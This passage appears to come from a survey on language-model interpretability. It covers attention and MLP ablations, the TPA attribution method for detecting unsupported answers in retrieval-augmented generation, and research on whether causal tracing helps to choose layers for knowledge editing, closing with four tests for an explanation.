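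The other main experiment compared attention with MLPs at the last token, this time suppressing them at all positions. The table gives results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when". The rank is the new position, by likelihood, of the token that was originally most likely.

| Suppressed from layer | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without MLPs |
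|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the final choice of token depends more directly on the MLPs than on attention. The original token's rank supports this when suppression starts early, but when it starts at layer 12 or 16, the token ranks higher without the MLPs than without attention. Suppressing the MLPs still changes the entropy far more, so on this prompt the later MLPs seem to matter more for how concentrated the probability is than for which token comes first.

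The published results cover two prompts and one small model. Setting a component's output to zero can also push the stream into states that never occur normally. Nishikawa and colleagues acknowledge this and leave comparisons with other kinds of ablation to future work.

### Unsupported answers in retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents fetched for it, but the answer sometimes contains claims that the documents don't support. An input attribution could estimate how much each word of the answer depends on the documents. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also estimates how much each word depends on the model's own components.

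Like IG-Lens, their method applies a readout to the residual stream at successive depths. It credits the initial embedding with the next token's starting probability, and each attention block, each MLP and the final normalisation with the change it causes in that probability. These terms sum exactly to the final probability.

The method then divides the attention terms among the question, the documents, the earlier words of the answer and the current token. Together with the MLPs, the initial embedding and the final normalisation, this gives seven sources. Lu and colleagues average each source's contribution separately for 18 parts of speech, then train a classifier on the resulting 126 numbers per answer to detect unsupported answers.

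The main evidence for the method is how well the classifier does on answers it wasn't trained on. The table shows F1 scores on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people have checked against the documents.

| Model that wrote the answers | Full method | Seven sources averaged over all words | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.719 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.773 |
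| Llama3-8B | 0.784 | 0.746 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.870 | 0.849 | 0.800 |

The full method had the highest score for all four models, although its lead for Llama3-8B was not statistically significant. Without the parts of speech, the seven sources did worse than the best earlier method for three of the four models. On Dolly, a dataset of only 100 answers per model, the full method beat the best earlier method for two of three models, and the seven sources alone did so for none. Much of the method's success therefore comes from combining the sources with parts of speech. That makes sense, since relying on an MLP for the word "the" is normal, but relying on one for a name may be a warning sign.

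The exact sum doesn't prove that the seven sources are the real origins of a token. Lu and colleagues divide each attention term among the heads using a softmax of the heads' contributions to the token's logit. If two heads contribute 1 and −1, and the attention block raises the probability by 0.1, the heads are credited with 0.088 and 0.012 of that increase, so the second head gets positive credit even though it lowered the logit.

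Each head's credit then goes to the tokens in proportion to that head's attention weights. This can give too much credit to the first token, which is an attention sink and counts here as part of the question.

The term for the final normalisation depends even more on a convention, because it exists only when the readout at earlier depths omits that normalisation. If the readout included the normalisation, as in IG-Lens, the term would be zero and its share would go to the other sources.

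In Llama2-7B, the normalisation's contribution to numerals is one of the strongest signals of whether an answer is supported. High values suggest an unsupported answer in that model but a supported one in Llama2-13B. A classifier trained separately for each model can use such a signal, but it isn't evidence that normalisation causes models to invent numbers.

Lu and colleagues also removed sources from the classifier's inputs one at a time. Removing the normalisation reduced the F1 score for Llama3-8B by 5.83%. Because they left the language model unchanged, their results show which inputs help detect unsupported answers, but not what would prevent them.

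### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

Researchers have argued, mostly in connection with facts, about whether the best place to change a behaviour is where it comes from. ROME and MEMIT change the weights of selected MLPs to make a model state a new fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Both methods use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to select the layers. An experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

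In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing effects with editing success for 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and found no useful relationship. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

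This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

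The relationship was strongest when the editing task resembled tracing, in that the aim was to produce the correct answer from a noisy input. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. An edit adds a new source, and its success depends on how the later layers transport it, so it can succeed at a layer that contributed little to the original answer.

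Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined whether a successful edit shows where in a model a behaviour is located. They studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. Earlier work had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads made answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to randomly chosen heads had much less effect.

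Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, which weakened what had looked like strong evidence that the selected heads were special. Both came close to the performance of fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model. Five of 24 single heads chosen at random also worked about as well. So a successful edit in one place is weak evidence that the behaviour comes from there, unless similar edits fail elsewhere.

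Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further work in which tracing scores predicted editing success poorly, and selects layers by their gradients instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the traced layer can depend on the wording. Three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gave layers 12, 16 and 20. *Moir* (2026) still selects its editing layers by tracing, and reports that the layer with the strongest effect in a Qwen3 model moved from 8 to 14 after instruction tuning.

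Two studies of other kinds of model are more favourable to tracing. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits worked better and were more specific at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared traced layers with the last three layers of Gemma 3. The traced layers did better on four of five measures, but three of these gains were below half a percentage point. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, since late layers are often a poor place to edit.

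*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares causal tracing, a gradient method and the removal of MLP outputs in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All three methods identified roughly the same layers, with rank correlations of at least 0.90 between tracing and the other two. In one model, LLaDA, the layers' tracing scores had a correlation of 0.98 with their editing success. In another, Dream, the tracing scores fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success did not follow the same pattern. Agreement between localization methods therefore doesn't guarantee that their results will help with editing, and Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them.

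The correlation of 0.98 is consistent with the 2023 result because Park and Jo averaged over many facts before comparing layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing can find a range of layers that works well on average without showing where to edit a particular fact.

### Four tests for an explanation

These cases suggest four tests that an account should pass before anyone reads it as an explanation:

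- **It sums to the total.** Otherwise, part of the change is missing or counted twice. This is the easiest test to pass, because many different splits are exact.
- **It survives a change of convention.** The main conclusion should stay the same under another reasonable readout, baseline, measure or rule for sharing interactions.
- **It predicts interventions.** Changing a source in the model should have the predicted effect, and similar changes elsewhere should not.
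- **It bears on the behaviour itself.** Changing the source should change the behaviour that the account is meant to explain, which removing Zhu's cross-term failed to do.

| Test | Planning "a" or "an" | Attention and MLPs | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums to the total | Yes, with attention and normalisation fixed | Yes for each layer's update, but the study does not add up effects on the output | Yes |
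| Survives a change of convention | Not tested with another kind of transcoder | No, since rank and entropy disagree about the later layers | No for the normalisation term, and not tested for the rest |
| Predicts interventions | Yes, with random features as a control | Partly, since later suppression usually matters less | Not tested on the language model |
| Bears on the behaviour | Yes, since boosting the features makes the correct article more likely | Only for next-token predictions on two prompts | Yes for detection, but not shown for prevention |

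The planning study does best, although its result for articles doesn't extend to whole lines of verse. It falls short mainly on the second test, which Hanna and Ameisen could address by rebuilding the graphs with cross-layer transcoders, or with the model's own neurons as nodes, and checking whether the influence on "an" still passes through a representation of the planned noun.
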